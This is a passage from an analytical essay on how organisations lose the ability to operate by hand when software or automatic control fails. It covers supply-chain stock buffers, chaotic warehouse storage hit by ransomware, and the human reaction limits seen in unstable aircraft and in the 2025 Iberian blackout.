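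In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami stopped hundreds of Toyota's suppliers, including a Renesas factory that made a large share of the world's microcontrollers for cars. Although customers sent staff to help with the repairs, the factory took nearly three months to restart. Toyota knew its processes at least as well as it had in 1997, but its production took about six months to return to normal. According to Supply Chain Digest, Toyota then began a programme to cut recovery time throughout its supply chain to two weeks.

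### The chip shortage of 2021

For parts whose recovery time it could not shorten that much, Toyota lengthened the survival time. After 2011 it asked suppliers to hold between two and six months' worth of chips, matching the stock of each chip to the time it took to arrive after an order.

The pandemic tested this rule. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020 because they expected sales to collapse, and chipmakers sold the capacity to laptop and phone makers. Car sales recovered within months, but the carmakers then had to wait behind the chipmakers' other customers. In April 2021, Ford warned that it would lose about half its planned production for the quarter. The consultancy AlixPartners later estimated that the industry would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of the shortage. Toyota kept close to its plans until August, when it announced it would cut September's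 worldwide output by about 40%. By then the shortage had outlasted some of its stock, and Covid outbreaks had closed parts factories in Southeast Asia.

Stock may not explain the whole difference, since Toyota's sales had recovered early in 2020 and it had less reason to cancel orders. But Toyota had months to look for other suppliers while its rivals were already parking half-finished cars. Even if a buffer runs out before the repair is complete, it shortens the production loss by as long as it lasted.

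A US government survey found that the median chip buyer held 40 days of stock in 2019 and less than five in 2021. Even before the shortage, 40 days was too little for chips that took several months to make, though it would have been more than enough for car seats, which a nearby supplier can make in hours.

### Jaguar Land Rover

In the earlier cases a part ran out, but Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker in India's Tata group, had the parts and lost the use of the systems that moved them. JLR (2025) announced on 2 September 2025 that it had shut down all its global systems in response to a cyber incident. It built no vehicles for the rest of that month, restarted in stages from 8 October and reached normal production by mid-November.

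The lines stopped because a car plant builds cars in many combinations of colour and equipment, and some of the bulkier parts, such as seats, arrive in the same order as the cars on the line. London Business School's *The new cybersecurity imperative* gives the database that keeps parts in sequence as an example of a system that controls no machinery but halts the assembly line when it fails. The attack also cut suppliers off from JLR's ordering system, so they could neither see schedules nor dispatch parts, according to Supply Chain Digital's *How JLR's Hack Reshaped Thinking on Supply Chain Resilience*. Asahi's staff could take beer orders by telephone because a crate of Super Dry suits any customer, but a set of tan leather seats fits only the cars ordered with them. More seats in stock would have helped only if JLR held every version and had a paper list of which car got which.

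The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber incidents by their cost, estimated the damage at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 UK organisations. It put lost output at close to 5,000 cars a week and JLR's own loss at £108 million a week in fixed costs and missed profit. These modelled figures from October assumed a steady recovery lasting until early January, but JLR was back to normal about seven weeks sooner. If the recovery was steady, JLR lost around seven and a half weeks' production instead of eleven, so the true total may be well below £1.9 billion. The effect still showed in figures from the ONS, the UK's statistics office. Motor vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September, which took 0.17 percentage points off GDP.

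The suppliers' main buffer was cash. Those that were owed money and could not deliver could last only as long as their bank balance covered wages and rent. The BBC's *JLR suppliers with 'days of cash' left* reported that by late September some had seven to ten days left. At least one had received nothing from JLR since 29 August, because the systems that handled invoices were down too. The Black Country Chamber of Commerce's *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack* (2025) reported a quick survey of 84 firms, most of them in JLR's supply chain. Of these, 35% had cut hours or sent staff home and 14% were already making redundancies. Firms in trouble were presumably keener to answer, so the proportions for the whole supply chain may be lower.

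One small supplier had sold machinery and a truck and moved from two buildings into one. That lengthened its survival time and potentially JLR's recovery time, since the supplier would need the machinery once orders resumed. Calculations like the one with the car seats treat the repair as a fixed number of days, but it can get harder during a long stoppage.

The government considered buying parts from the suppliers to keep them in business until the lines restarted. Sarah Edwards, an MP who had met ten of the firms, told the BBC that it would be hard to store the parts, protect them from damage and check their quality in a just-in-time operation. The suppliers preferred an advance payment for future orders. JLR eventually did something similar through a £500 million scheme, paying qualifying suppliers when it scheduled production, before they delivered. But in December, the Greater Birmingham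 Chambers of Commerce's *Christmas crunch time for JLR supply chain* (2025) quoted an accountant who said that firms further down the chain were still waiting for the money to reach them.

### What it would cost to put the stock back

A plant that builds 1,000 cars a day, five days a week, and buys £15,000 of parts for each would need £75 million of stock to hold five days' supply of every part. If interest, storage, insurance and spoilage come to 20% a year, holding that stock would cost £15 million a year, or about £60 a car. JLR lost £108 million a week on roughly the same number of cars. At that rate, the stock would pay for itself if it prevented one week-long stoppage every seven years. If the plant could make up two-thirds of the lost cars with overtime (Toyota made up more), the stock would need to prevent one such stoppage about every two and a half years.

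If the parts for one car fill ten cubic metres in their racks, a plant that builds 1,000 cars a day needs 50,000 cubic metres to store five days' worth. Stacked five metres high, with half the floor left for aisles, the racks would cover 20,000 square metres, nearly three football pitches. Few car plants have that much empty space next to the line. People may also struggle to find parts in a modern warehouse if the software fails. If suppliers can produce 5% more than the plant uses, building up that stock takes 100 working days.

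In hindsight, a smaller stock of well-chosen parts looks much better. Aisin's valves cost between 770 and 1,400 yen each, so five days' supply for every customer would have cost at most 230 million yen, and about 46 million yen a year to hold. Nishiguchi and Beaudet expected unavoidable losses of 20 to 30 billion yen from the fire, so the stock would have been worth having even if such a fire came once in four hundred years. But Toyota did not know which part would fail, and Nishiguchi and Beaudet thought it too expensive to hold buffers for all of the more than 30,000 parts they counted in a car.

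Companies can decide where to rebuild buffers by ranking parts by the damage their loss would do. *Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi et al.) describes a method, used at Ford, that estimates the damage from losing each supplier site before considering how likely that loss is. Supply Chain Digest reported that Ford could have survived without some sites for many months, sometimes nearly a year, so it could cut stock there. Some of the money for buffers may therefore already be tied up in stock of less critical parts.

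Carmakers did some of this after 2021. Ford and General Motors made agreements directly with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, after previously leaving chip purchasing mostly to their suppliers. General Motors also planned to replace most of its many chip types with three families. Merging types reduces the stock a firm needs, because a shortage of one can no longer coincide with a surplus of another. If sixteen types each need a safety stock of 100 chips, and their demand varies independently, a single type that replaces them all needs about 400 instead of 1,600.

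The changes were limited. In October 2025, while JLR was restarting its lines, the Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, led Beijing to block exports of the chips Nexperia packaged in China, which were most of its output. These were simple components that cost a few pence each, the kind that takes the least money and space to stock. Within two weeks, the European carmakers' association warned that stocks would last only a few more weeks, and by the end of the month Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico because it lacked the chips.

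## Warehouses that only software can navigate

JLR lost the software that matched parts to cars. In many large warehouses, software also holds the only record of where each item is. If staff lose access to that software, they may have no way to find an item a customer ordered, even when it is a few metres away.

A traditional warehouse gives each product its own shelf, as a supermarket does. In chaotic storage, also called random stow, workers put goods into any free space, and a database records what is where. Lieu (2005) spent six months inside Amazon and described the method in *Impact of Inventory Storage and Retrieval Schemes on Productivity*. Amazon's warehouse in Reno, Nevada, kept 70% to 75% of its products this way, in more than 227,000 bins.

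### Stowing, picking and routing

A worker stowing a delivery scans an item, looks for a bin with room and scans the bin's label. Amazon gave its stowers only a few guidelines, such as putting heavy goods on the bottom shelf and keeping similar items out of neighbouring bins so that pickers don't grab the wrong one. Unrelated goods, such as a novel, a lipstick and a hose fitting, may therefore share a bin.

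When a customer orders the novel, the software finds every bin that holds a copy and assigns one. Amazon's rule in 2005 was to use the bin closest to empty, which freed space for new deliveries. The software then groups the novel with other items on order, works out a path past their bins and sends it to a picker's handheld scanner. Lieu estimated that a slightly below-average picker collected 150 items an hour.

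Chaotic storage saves space because products don't all reach their maximum stock at once. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 products, and the stock of each falls steadily from 100 units after a delivery to none just before the next. With fixed shelves, every product needs room for 100 units, so the warehouse needs 100,000 spaces, and on average half of them are empty. If goods can go anywhere and deliveries arrive at unrelated times, total stock averages 50,000 units and almost never exceeds 53,000.

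Storing the same item in several places also reduces congestion. If 300 customers an hour order the same toy and each picker needs ten seconds at its shelf, the shelf is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. Under the standard formula for a single-server queue, pickers would spend an average of one minute there, mostly waiting. With the toy in ten bins around the building, each bin gets 30 visits an hour and the average falls to about eleven seconds.

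*Stowage Decisions in Multi-Zone Storage Systems* (Yuan, Cezik and Graves, 2017) studies the same problem in warehouses divided into zones, each with its own pickers. If all of a product's stock is in one zone, a rush of orders can overwhelm the pickers there while others have little to do. Random stow does not always prevent this, because a product that arrives rarely and in large batches may still end up mostly in one zone. In a simulation of 100 products and six zones, two rules balanced the work well. One split each delivery between two zones, and the other sent it to the zone with the least expected work. The second rule requires a running tally of what every zone holds and how fast it sells.

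### Shelves that come to the picker

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose robots carry shelves to people. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers Enables Humans and Robots* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023), written by Amazon employees, describes how the company uses them. Workers stow goods on pods, which are mobile shelving units arranged in a grid. A robot drives under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a worker at the edge of the grid, who takes out the items on order. The robot then sets the pod down in an empty cell, usually a different one. To find an item, one needs to know which pod it is on and where that pod currently is.

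The software decides which orders to fill next, which pods to use and which worker should receive them. It plans tens of minutes of work, carries out the first minute and then plans again with the latest orders. The full problem has about 3.8 million variables and 7.6 million constraints, which is too large to solve every minute, so the software breaks it into four smaller steps.

Compared with Amazon's earlier software, this cut the distance robots drive per item by 62% and the number of robots by 31%, which saved half a billion dollars between 2017 and 2020. Workers in robotic warehouses also pick faster than workers who walk to the shelves, and the buildings hold 40% more stock in the same storage area. In MIT Technology Review's *The secret to stopping the robot apocalypse?*, Tye Brady, then chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, said that tens of thousands of simultaneous orders were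 "getting beyond what a human can do". He was defending the robots as helpers to a growing workforce, but his remark also implies that the workforce could not do the work without them.

### Searching without the database

Suppose a warehouse where people walk to the shelves loses its database, and a customer wants an item that is in 10 of its 500,000 bins. Those ten bins divide the rest into eleven stretches of equal average length, so someone searching bin by bin opens an average of about 45,000 bins (500,000/11) before finding the item. At three seconds a bin, not counting walking, that takes 38 hours, compared with 24 seconds when the database was working.

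If the same bins held goods in alphabetical order, a searcher could check the middle bin, see whether the item came earlier or later, and repeat with the half that remained. This would take about 19 checks, or a minute plus the walking, and signs at the ends of the aisles would cut out most of the walking.

A hundred people could find one item in under half an hour, but the warehouse has thousands of orders open. If each searcher looks for twenty items at once, about one bin in 2,500 holds something on the list, and a searcher finds an item roughly every two hours. A thousand searchers would then find 480 items an hour, about as many as three pickers with a working database. If 10,000 different items were on order, one bin in five would hold one of them, and a searcher who could remember the whole list would find an item every 15 seconds. People can't remember that many items, so only software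 benefits from a long list of orders in this way.

Orders for several items take even longer, because they aren't complete until the longest search ends. Three people each searching for one item of a three-item order would need about 68 hours on average to complete it. Meanwhile, the items they had already found would take up space. Allgor and colleagues describe a wall of shelves that holds partly picked orders until their remaining items arrive, and picking stalls if the wall fills up.

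The better response is therefore to stop shipping and count everything, which would be quicker than searching. At a minute a bin, counting the contents of 500,000 bins would take about 8,300 hours, or two long shifts for 400 people. The results would have to go into a new database, because a paper record made bin by bin doesn't help someone look up a product by name.

A process becomes unreadable to people when its order exists only in the machine's records. In a warehouse with fixed shelves, experienced workers know the aisles, newcomers can read the labels, and either would notice a kettle among the novels. In chaotic storage, as Lieu observed, it is hard even to tell that an item is in the wrong place without the central index. Even twenty years of experience helps very little there. This can stop a process even when workers could otherwise handle the volume by hand, since pickers are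 fast enough once they know where to go.

Lieu also proposed that when a product was in several bins, the software should choose one between three and five feet from the floor, where goods are easiest to reach. Fast-selling goods would gradually gather on those shelves, and each picker would save an estimated 65 hours a year. The staff need to know so little that they would require no retraining, which Lieu counted as a merit. They would keep following the scanner as the software changed where goods were stored.

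Dependence on an index is older than computers. Large libraries have long shelved some books by size to save space and relied on a catalogue to find them. But people could read the catalogue cards, and a book might stay in one place for decades. Chaotic storage combines an index that people don't see with locations that change all day. (Program code that no person has read is unreadable in a similar way.)

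### Bakker Logistiek, Morrisons and Askul

Bakker Logistiek, a Dutch firm that stores and delivers food for supermarkets, lost its software to ransomware on the night of 4 April 2021. Four days later, its director, Toon Verhoeven, said that everything went "a bit slower" by hand but that shops would not run out, according to Loginext's *Bakker Logistics drives fewer freights due to hack* (2021). That weekend, customers of Albert Heijn, a large Dutch supermarket chain, found the packaged cheese shelves empty.

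By then Verhoeven had a different account. Bakker could not receive orders, and its staff had lost track of the stock. "These are very large warehouses, you don't go looking for a pallet," he said, according to Loginext's *Hack at Bakker Logistics solved, AH shelves stocked again* (2021). They also could not plan routes for hundreds of lorries by hand. Three warehouses went without software for a week. Oussoren (2021) reported that cheese deliveries stopped for three days. Supply Chain Movement's *Hack at logistics service provider causes cheese shortage* reported that half the lorries, with about 250 drivers, could not go out.

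Verhoeven's remark about pallets fits chaotic storage, but a warehouse with fixed places would be almost as hard to use if only the software recorded where things were. Being unable to find the pallets was only one of the three problems he listed, and the lost orders alone might have stopped the cheese deliveries. Most of the other supermarkets Bakker supplied had their own intermediate storage and barely noticed the disruption, according to DutchNews' *Supermarkets cheesed off after dairy supplier is hacked* (2021).

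Morrisons, a British supermarket chain with about 500 stores, recovered better from a similar loss. In November 2024, ransomware hit Blue Yonder, an American company whose software runs warehouses for many retailers. Morrisons lost the systems for its fresh food and bread depots, which had a million cases on the floor and another half a million on suppliers' lorries outside. Logistics Matters' *Morrisons group director for logistics on the firm’s ransomware comeback* (2024) reprints an account by Ross Eggleton, who ran the recovery. On the first day, staff went back to paper picking sheets, as in the 1990s. On the third day they counted all the stock, and on the fourth, one site began using a new warehouse system that Morrisons had set up on its own servers. Within ten days every site had it.

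So people can keep a large warehouse network going for several days without its software. The kind of stock probably helped. A million cases at 60 to a pallet make about 17,000 pallets, which a hundred people could count in three hours at a pallet a minute each. Fresh food also leaves within days, so any confusion about it is short-lived. But the service was much reduced. Morrisons' chief executive, Rami Baitieh, was less positive than Eggleton, saying in Tech Monitor that the company could not track its stock for several days, that availability "fell significantly", and that Christmas sales suffered. Eggleton was praising his team and Baitieh was explaining slower sales growth, so each had a reason to slant his account. Both accounts are consistent with a paper system that kept some food moving until new software arrived.

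Askul, a Japanese company that sells office supplies and household goods, took far longer to recover. 服部's *アスクルが目指すサステナブルなEC物流*, a company presentation for Japan's transport ministry, lists highly automated equipment as a feature of Askul's logistics, which ran on ten main distribution centres. On 19 October 2025, ransomware encrypted the systems that ran its centres, and Askul stopped taking and shipping orders. It began trial shipments late that month with just 37 items, including copy paper and toilet paper, and planned to expand to 237, according to The Japan Times. Businesses had to order by fax until limited online sales resumed about six weeks after the attack, according to The Record's *Japan’s Askul resumes limited online sales 6 weeks after ransomware attack*.

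Copy paper and toilet paper are bulky and sell quickly, so they probably fill whole pallets that anyone can recognise on sight. That would make them the easiest goods to ship without a database, much as Super Dry was the easiest beer for Asahi's clerks to process. But Askul's software also ran conveyors and other machinery, and losing those could have delayed small items even if staff had known where they all were.

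### Would a printed list be enough?

If the problem is a missing list of locations, a warehouse could print one every morning. For 500,000 bins with eight products in each, the list would have four million lines, or about 67,000 pages at sixty lines a page. Clerks could divide it up by product, look up each item on order and write out slips for the pickers. At half a minute per item, handling 10,000 items an hour would take 83 clerks, and perhaps another 83 to record new deliveries. A large warehouse might find that many among staff who would otherwise be idle.

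The faster stock moves, the sooner the list goes out of date. Lieu reported that Amazon's stock turned over 18 to 19 times a year, so about 5% of it left on an average day. If every unit is equally likely to leave, 5% of the entries are wrong after a day, 30% after a week and 78% after a month. A week-old list would still be usable for a product in ten bins, because a picker would usually find it on the first or second try. But a product that turns over every two days has 39% of its entries wrong after one day and 97% after a week. The list therefore becomes unreliable soonest for fast-selling products, which pickers need to find most often.

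In a building where people can walk to the shelves, a stock list printed that morning could keep some goods moving for days if clerks updated it after every pick and delivery. Without those updates, two pickers would soon go to the same bin for the last copy of a book. An electronic copy would be cheaper and more up to date, but it has to be kept where an attacker can't reach it. Trend Micro's *アスクル株式会社のランサムウェア攻撃被害報告書を読み解く* (2025) quotes Askul's own report on the attack, which explains that the backups were in the same data centre as the logistics systems and that the ransomware encrypted both.

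A robotic warehouse also needs a list of pod positions. Suppose it has 20,000 pods and 100 workstations, and each station receives a pod every minute. Robots would move pods 6,000 times an hour. If each move took a random pod, about a quarter of the pods would be somewhere new within an hour, and a list from that morning would be mostly wrong by lunch. A copy saved when the robots stopped would stay accurate, since the pods would stop too.

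Even with a perfect list, people would struggle to reach the goods. The lanes between the pods are for robots, some pods are hidden behind others, and the pods stand on legs, so nobody can wheel them out of the way. Amazon could rearrange the pods to make aisles, but it would lose the space it saved by packing them closely. To match the density of a warehouse where people walk, it would first have to move about 29% of the building's stock elsewhere.

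The British Library also has a store that people can't easily run themselves. After a cyberattack in October 2023, its reading rooms switched to paper, but deliveries stopped from Boston Spa in Yorkshire, where it keeps more than 75% of its collection, according to Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026). In the newspaper building there, robotic cranes fetch bound volumes from a dark store with too little oxygen for a fire to burn. Fine Books Magazine's *British Library Cyber Attack* (2024) reported that this building reopened in October 2024, restoring access to the last of the library's printed collections. The library was also rebuilding many other systems in the year after the attack, so the store itself may account for only part of the delay.

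## Control loops faster than human reaction

An aircraft in flight or a power grid keeps changing while people decide what to do, and a correction that arrives too late can make matters worse. Even skilled people who know what to do may fail because they react too slowly. Warehouse staff who lose their database, by contrast, can stop shipping and count the goods, which stay where they are. The physics of the aircraft or grid determines how fast people must react, whereas in markets and war an opponent can set the pace.

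### Feedback and the time to double

A feedback controller repeatedly measures something, compares it with a target and acts to shrink the difference. A thermostat does this with a heater. If it fails in winter, the room cools over hours towards the outdoor temperature and stays there, so the occupants have time to light a fire. Engineers call such a system stable. A broom balanced on a palm is unstable, because the further it leans, the faster it falls.

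In many unstable systems, a small error grows in proportion to its size. An error that starts at e₀ reaches e₀ × exp(t/T) after t seconds, where T is a constant of the system, so it doubles every 0.69T seconds. Halving the starting error with better instruments gives only 0.69T more seconds before the error reaches a given size.

For a uniform stick on a palm, T = √(2L/3g), where L is the stick's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 1.2-metre broom has a T of 0.29 seconds, so its lean doubles every 0.20 seconds. An 18-centimetre pencil has a T of 0.11 seconds, so its lean doubles every 0.08 seconds. Weight hardly matters, and *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) calculated that a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick. Balancing a stick while looking at a low point on it is much harder than balancing a shorter stick while watching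 its tip.

### How much delay a controller can tolerate

Suppose a controller pushes back in proportion to the error, at k centimetres a second for each centimetre. Without correction, each centimetre of error adds 1/T centimetres a second, so k must exceed 1/T or the error keeps growing. If every push takes d seconds to arrive, the pushes from the last d seconds have not yet arrived, and the controller cannot cancel them. For a slowly changing error of one centimetre, they add up to k × d centimetres, which is more than d/T. Once d reaches T, these pushes exceed the whole error, so the controller overshoots, corrects the overshoot just as late, and the swings grow.

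Solving the equation exactly gives the same limit. The longest delay that a proportional controller can tolerate is arctan(ωT)/ω, where ω = √(k² − 1/T²) is the frequency, in radians per second, at which the system starts to oscillate. This delay is always less than T and approaches T only when the correction is barely strong enough to stop the growth, so a slow controller cannot make up for its delay by correcting more strongly.

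A controller can tolerate a longer delay if it responds to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, describe an earlier result that limits this delay. For a system with one error that grows as exp(t/T), some linear controller with fixed settings can handle every delay from zero up to d if d is less than 2T, but none can if d is 2T or more. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Stability Margins by PID Control*, found the same factor of two in a related measure, the shift in a correction's timing, as a fraction of a cycle, that a loop can withstand. For the simplest unstable systems, responding to the error's rate of change doubled this shift, and responding to the error's accumulated past added nothing.

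A controller can in theory exceed the 2T limit and cope with any delay if the delay is constant and it has an exact model of the system, because it can then calculate where the system will be when the correction lands. But the error caused by a gust of wind or a small flaw in the model still grows by a factor of exp(d/T) before the first correction arrives. That factor is 7.4 when d is 2T and 148 when d is 5T. People are also poorly suited to this method because their delay is not constant. *Complexity of human response delay in intermittent control* (2018) asked volunteers to balance a simulated stick with a computer mouse and found that their delay varied widely from one response to the next.

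### Human reaction times

People usually take 0.2 seconds or a little more to press a button when a light comes on. They can be quicker in continuous tasks because they are already moving. *Random walk and balancing* gives a typical delay between nerve and muscle of around 0.1 seconds, and discusses a proposal that random jitter near the edge of stability lets people balancing a stick react even faster.

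*A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (Jex, McDonnell and Phatak, 1966) introduced a way to measure the limit directly. An operator steadies an unstable system while the apparatus makes it increasingly unstable, until the operator loses control. The point of loss depends mainly on the operator's effective delay. People who practise the task typically lose control when T falls to between 0.17 and 0.25 seconds, a time to double of 0.12 to 0.17 seconds. That is about what the proportional limit predicts for a delay of around 0.2 seconds. It also explains why people can balance a broom but not a pencil, whose 2T is only 0.22 seconds.

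How much a delay matters depends on the speed of the system. *To react or not to react?* (2014), another study of virtual stick balancing, argued that the delay has only a minor effect as long as it is a small fraction of the time the stick takes to fall. This is why a helmsman can steer a slow ship by hand even if it tends to wander off course.

Operators in the critical task also expect trouble and have nothing else to do, while a driver surprised by an obstacle may need 1.5 seconds to brake. Under the 2T limit, a person with a delay of 0.2 seconds can in theory control a system whose error doubles every 0.07 seconds. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the error must take at least 0.52 seconds to double. A person standing by to take over from a computer is more like the surprised driver, so plans that rely on takeover should assume the 1.5-second delay, and Bainbridge's plant operators would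 need even longer.

### Aircraft that need their computers

In a conventional aircraft, the centre of gravity lies ahead of the aerodynamic centre, the point where changes in lift act. If a gust raises the nose, the extra lift acts behind the centre of gravity and pushes the nose down again. The tail usually has to push downward to keep the aircraft level, so the wing must lift more than the aircraft's weight, which adds drag.

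The designers of the F-16 fighter, which first flew in 1974, put its centre of gravity behind its aerodynamic centre. According to Aviation Week's *Key F-16 Design Advances Highlight Multirole Functionality, New Tech*, this improved manoeuvrability and range and allowed a smaller tail. This design was possible because the F-16 has fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a computer that moves the control surfaces. The computer continuously corrects the aircraft's pitch while the pilot decides where to go.

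The X-29, an experimental American aircraft that first flew in 1984, took the idea much further. Its wings swept forward, with small control surfaces called canards close in front of them. At worst, an error in its pitch doubled in about 0.15 seconds, which makes T about 0.22 seconds. According to NASA (2021), its computers sent up to 40 commands a second to the control surfaces. An error could grow by about 12% between commands, but would reach two and a half times its original size during a pilot's delay of 0.2 seconds.

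On these figures, a pilot who corrected in simple proportion would be just inside the limit, since 0.2 is less than 0.22. But if the correction were more than 12% stronger than the minimum needed to stop the nose diverging, the swings would grow. At the aircraft's highest air loads, where engineers put the time to double at 0.14 seconds, that margin shrinks to 1.5%, and the time the control surfaces take to move would use up what was left. A pilot who anticipated well would have more margin, but would have to keep anticipating without a pause for the whole flight.

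A sudden computer failure would leave the pilot even less chance of recovering. If the nose were a tenth of a degree off when the computers stopped, the error would double seven times in just over a second and reach nearly 13 degrees. Christian Gelzer, chief historian at the NASA centre that tested the X-29, told CNN that if all three flight computers failed together, the engineers expected the aircraft to break up before the pilot could eject.

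The designers therefore used more machines as the X-29's fallback, giving each of its three digital computers an analog backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on, and if two failed, the aircraft switched to analog. Unlike the NATS backup, which ran the same code as the main system, the analog system could not share a programming error with the digital computers, although a broken sensor or a mistake about how the aircraft behaves could affect both.

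Shared faults matter more than the number of computers. If each of three computers fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. If one failure in a thousand comes from a flaw they share, all three fail together about once in ten million hours, or 100,000 times as often.

Converting an F-16 to manual control would require moving weight forward, enlarging the tail and fitting mechanical controls. That amounts to building a different aircraft, of a kind air forces once had, so the change would take as long as designing and buying a new fleet.

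### Inertia in a power grid

Most of the world outside the Americas runs its power grids at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). In a conventional grid, large generators spin in step at a speed tied to that frequency. If a power station suddenly disconnects, customers keep drawing the same amount of power. For the first moments, the remaining generators supply the difference from the energy of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

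Engineers measure this store of energy with the inertia constant, H, the number of seconds for which it could supply the system's full load. On a 30-gigawatt (GW) system with an H of 4 seconds, the machines hold 120 gigajoules. If the system loses 1 GW of supply, they give up 0.83% of that energy each second. Energy varies with the square of speed, so speed falls at half that rate, 0.42% a second, or 0.21 Hz. The swing equation puts this in general form:

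Rate of change of frequency = −(f × ΔP) / (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost supply, and S is the size of the system. If H is 2 seconds instead of 4, the frequency falls twice as fast, at 0.42 Hz per second.

According to the *System Defence Plan* (2022) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, some industrial customers and pumped-storage plants disconnect automatically once the frequency drops below 49.8 Hz. Below 49 Hz, relays start to cut off ordinary customers. At a steady 0.21 Hz a second, the frequency would reach 49.8 Hz in just under a second and 49 Hz in 4.8 seconds. With half the inertia, those times would be half a second and 2.4 seconds. No control room could telephone a power station in that time, let alone get an extra gigawatt from it. In practice the fall slows, because governors (devices that regulate the speed of turbines) admit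 more steam or water and motors draw less power as they slow down. With enough reserve, the frequency would stop falling well above 49 Hz.

Grid frequency falls in roughly a straight line, rather than doubling like the deviation in the X-29, so the time available depends on the distance to the first threshold. But crossing a threshold can make the fall steeper, because some generators are set to disconnect there. ENTSO-E's survey found about 19 GW of generation in continental Europe set to disconnect between 49.8 and 49 Hz, when generation is already short. Another 45 GW would disconnect at 48 Hz.

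Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that add no spinning mass, though they can be programmed to imitate it. As they replace steam turbines, H falls. ENTSO-E simulated the sudden loss of up to a tenth of supply during a sunny, windy hour. In the 2022 version, the frequency never fell faster than 1 Hz a second, the most that current protection systems can handle. In the 2030 version, it fell at up to 1.6 Hz a second, which would take it from 50 to 49 Hz in about 0.6 seconds. The frequency still stayed within its limits in every run, so ENTSO-E judged the automatic defences adequate for losses of up to 5%. The simulations left out cases in which the continental grid splits into pieces. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase II* (2024) covers those cases and compares how much extra rotating energy would prevent the splits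 that could black out the whole continent.

Human operators never did the fastest part of balancing a power grid, since automatic governors are older than power stations. But heavy rotors gave operators time for the next steps, such as calling for reserves. Fast batteries can make up for lost inertia by injecting power within a fraction of a second. A grid with enough of them may be just as reliable, but people would still have less time to act.

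### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the full report, calls it Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage. Many commentators blamed low inertia, but the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the expert panel's finding that "even with significantly higher inertia values" Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe.

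Voltage on long power lines depends on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth between equipment without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, so other equipment has to absorb it. In Spain, large conventional power stations did this, along with shunt reactors, which are big coils that operators switched in and out by hand.

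In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This worked, but it left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors a few minutes earlier, when the swings pushed the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use.

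The voltage rose from 12:32:00 onward. Large solar and wind plants were reducing their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when the grid needed them to absorb more. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected to protect itself from the high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces within the next two seconds. Each loss left less generation absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:24 the last link to France was lost.

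The operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first of these large losses, and another 19 before the next. The remaining reactors could have absorbed a lot of reactive power, and the panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of this kind could have prevented the cascade. But somebody had to notice the trend, choose a reactor and switch it in, and there was no time. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help, because it was designed for a shortage of supply. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

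The rules for classifying incidents are also written for slower disturbances. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a reprint of part of the final report, shows that Spanish voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds. An official voltage violation has to last more than 30 seconds, so the overvoltage behind the blackout did not count as one.

Switching reactors by hand had been adequate while voltage drifted with daily demand. Solar power supplied around 60% of Spain's electricity that morning, according to the German think tank Agora Energiewende (2026). Solar plants can change their output within seconds when prices or schedules change, and ENTSO-E found that some of these changes were about as abrupt as switching a piece of equipment. Here the grid sped up around a step that stayed manual, whereas organisations usually automate a step first and then adapt everything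 around it.

Machines could have provided the fast response instead of people. UKERC points out that solar and wind plants can regulate voltage themselves if the rules require it, and that Spain's grid operator had been waiting for its regulator to approve such a change. Britain, which does require some voltage control from these plants, met 98.8% of demand from zero-carbon sources (counting biomass) for half an hour on 22 April 2026. The panel also wanted Spain to keep within the normal European voltage range, which has an upper limit of 420 kilovolts. Spanish rules had allowed 435. A wider margin normally gives operators more time, but it may not have helped much that day, because voltages were below 420 at 12:32 and the first transformer still tripped within a minute.

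Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended automatic control of the reactors. In Enlit World's more cautious account, the panel said operators should analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach. Either way, people are likely to do less of the switching. This is probably right, but a future grid may then be allowed to run closer to its limits because it has automatic switches, and manual switching would be even less able to cope if they failed.

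Crews restarted the grid by bringing up some power stations without outside electricity and extending supply from France and Morocco. Several attempts to build up separate local areas failed, and some voice links between companies went dead, but Portugal's grid was complete again shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning. Engineers had been unable to hold the grid together for a minute, but they could rebuild it in sixteen hours because, with the grid dead, they could mostly choose when to take each step.

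### Plasma in a tokamak

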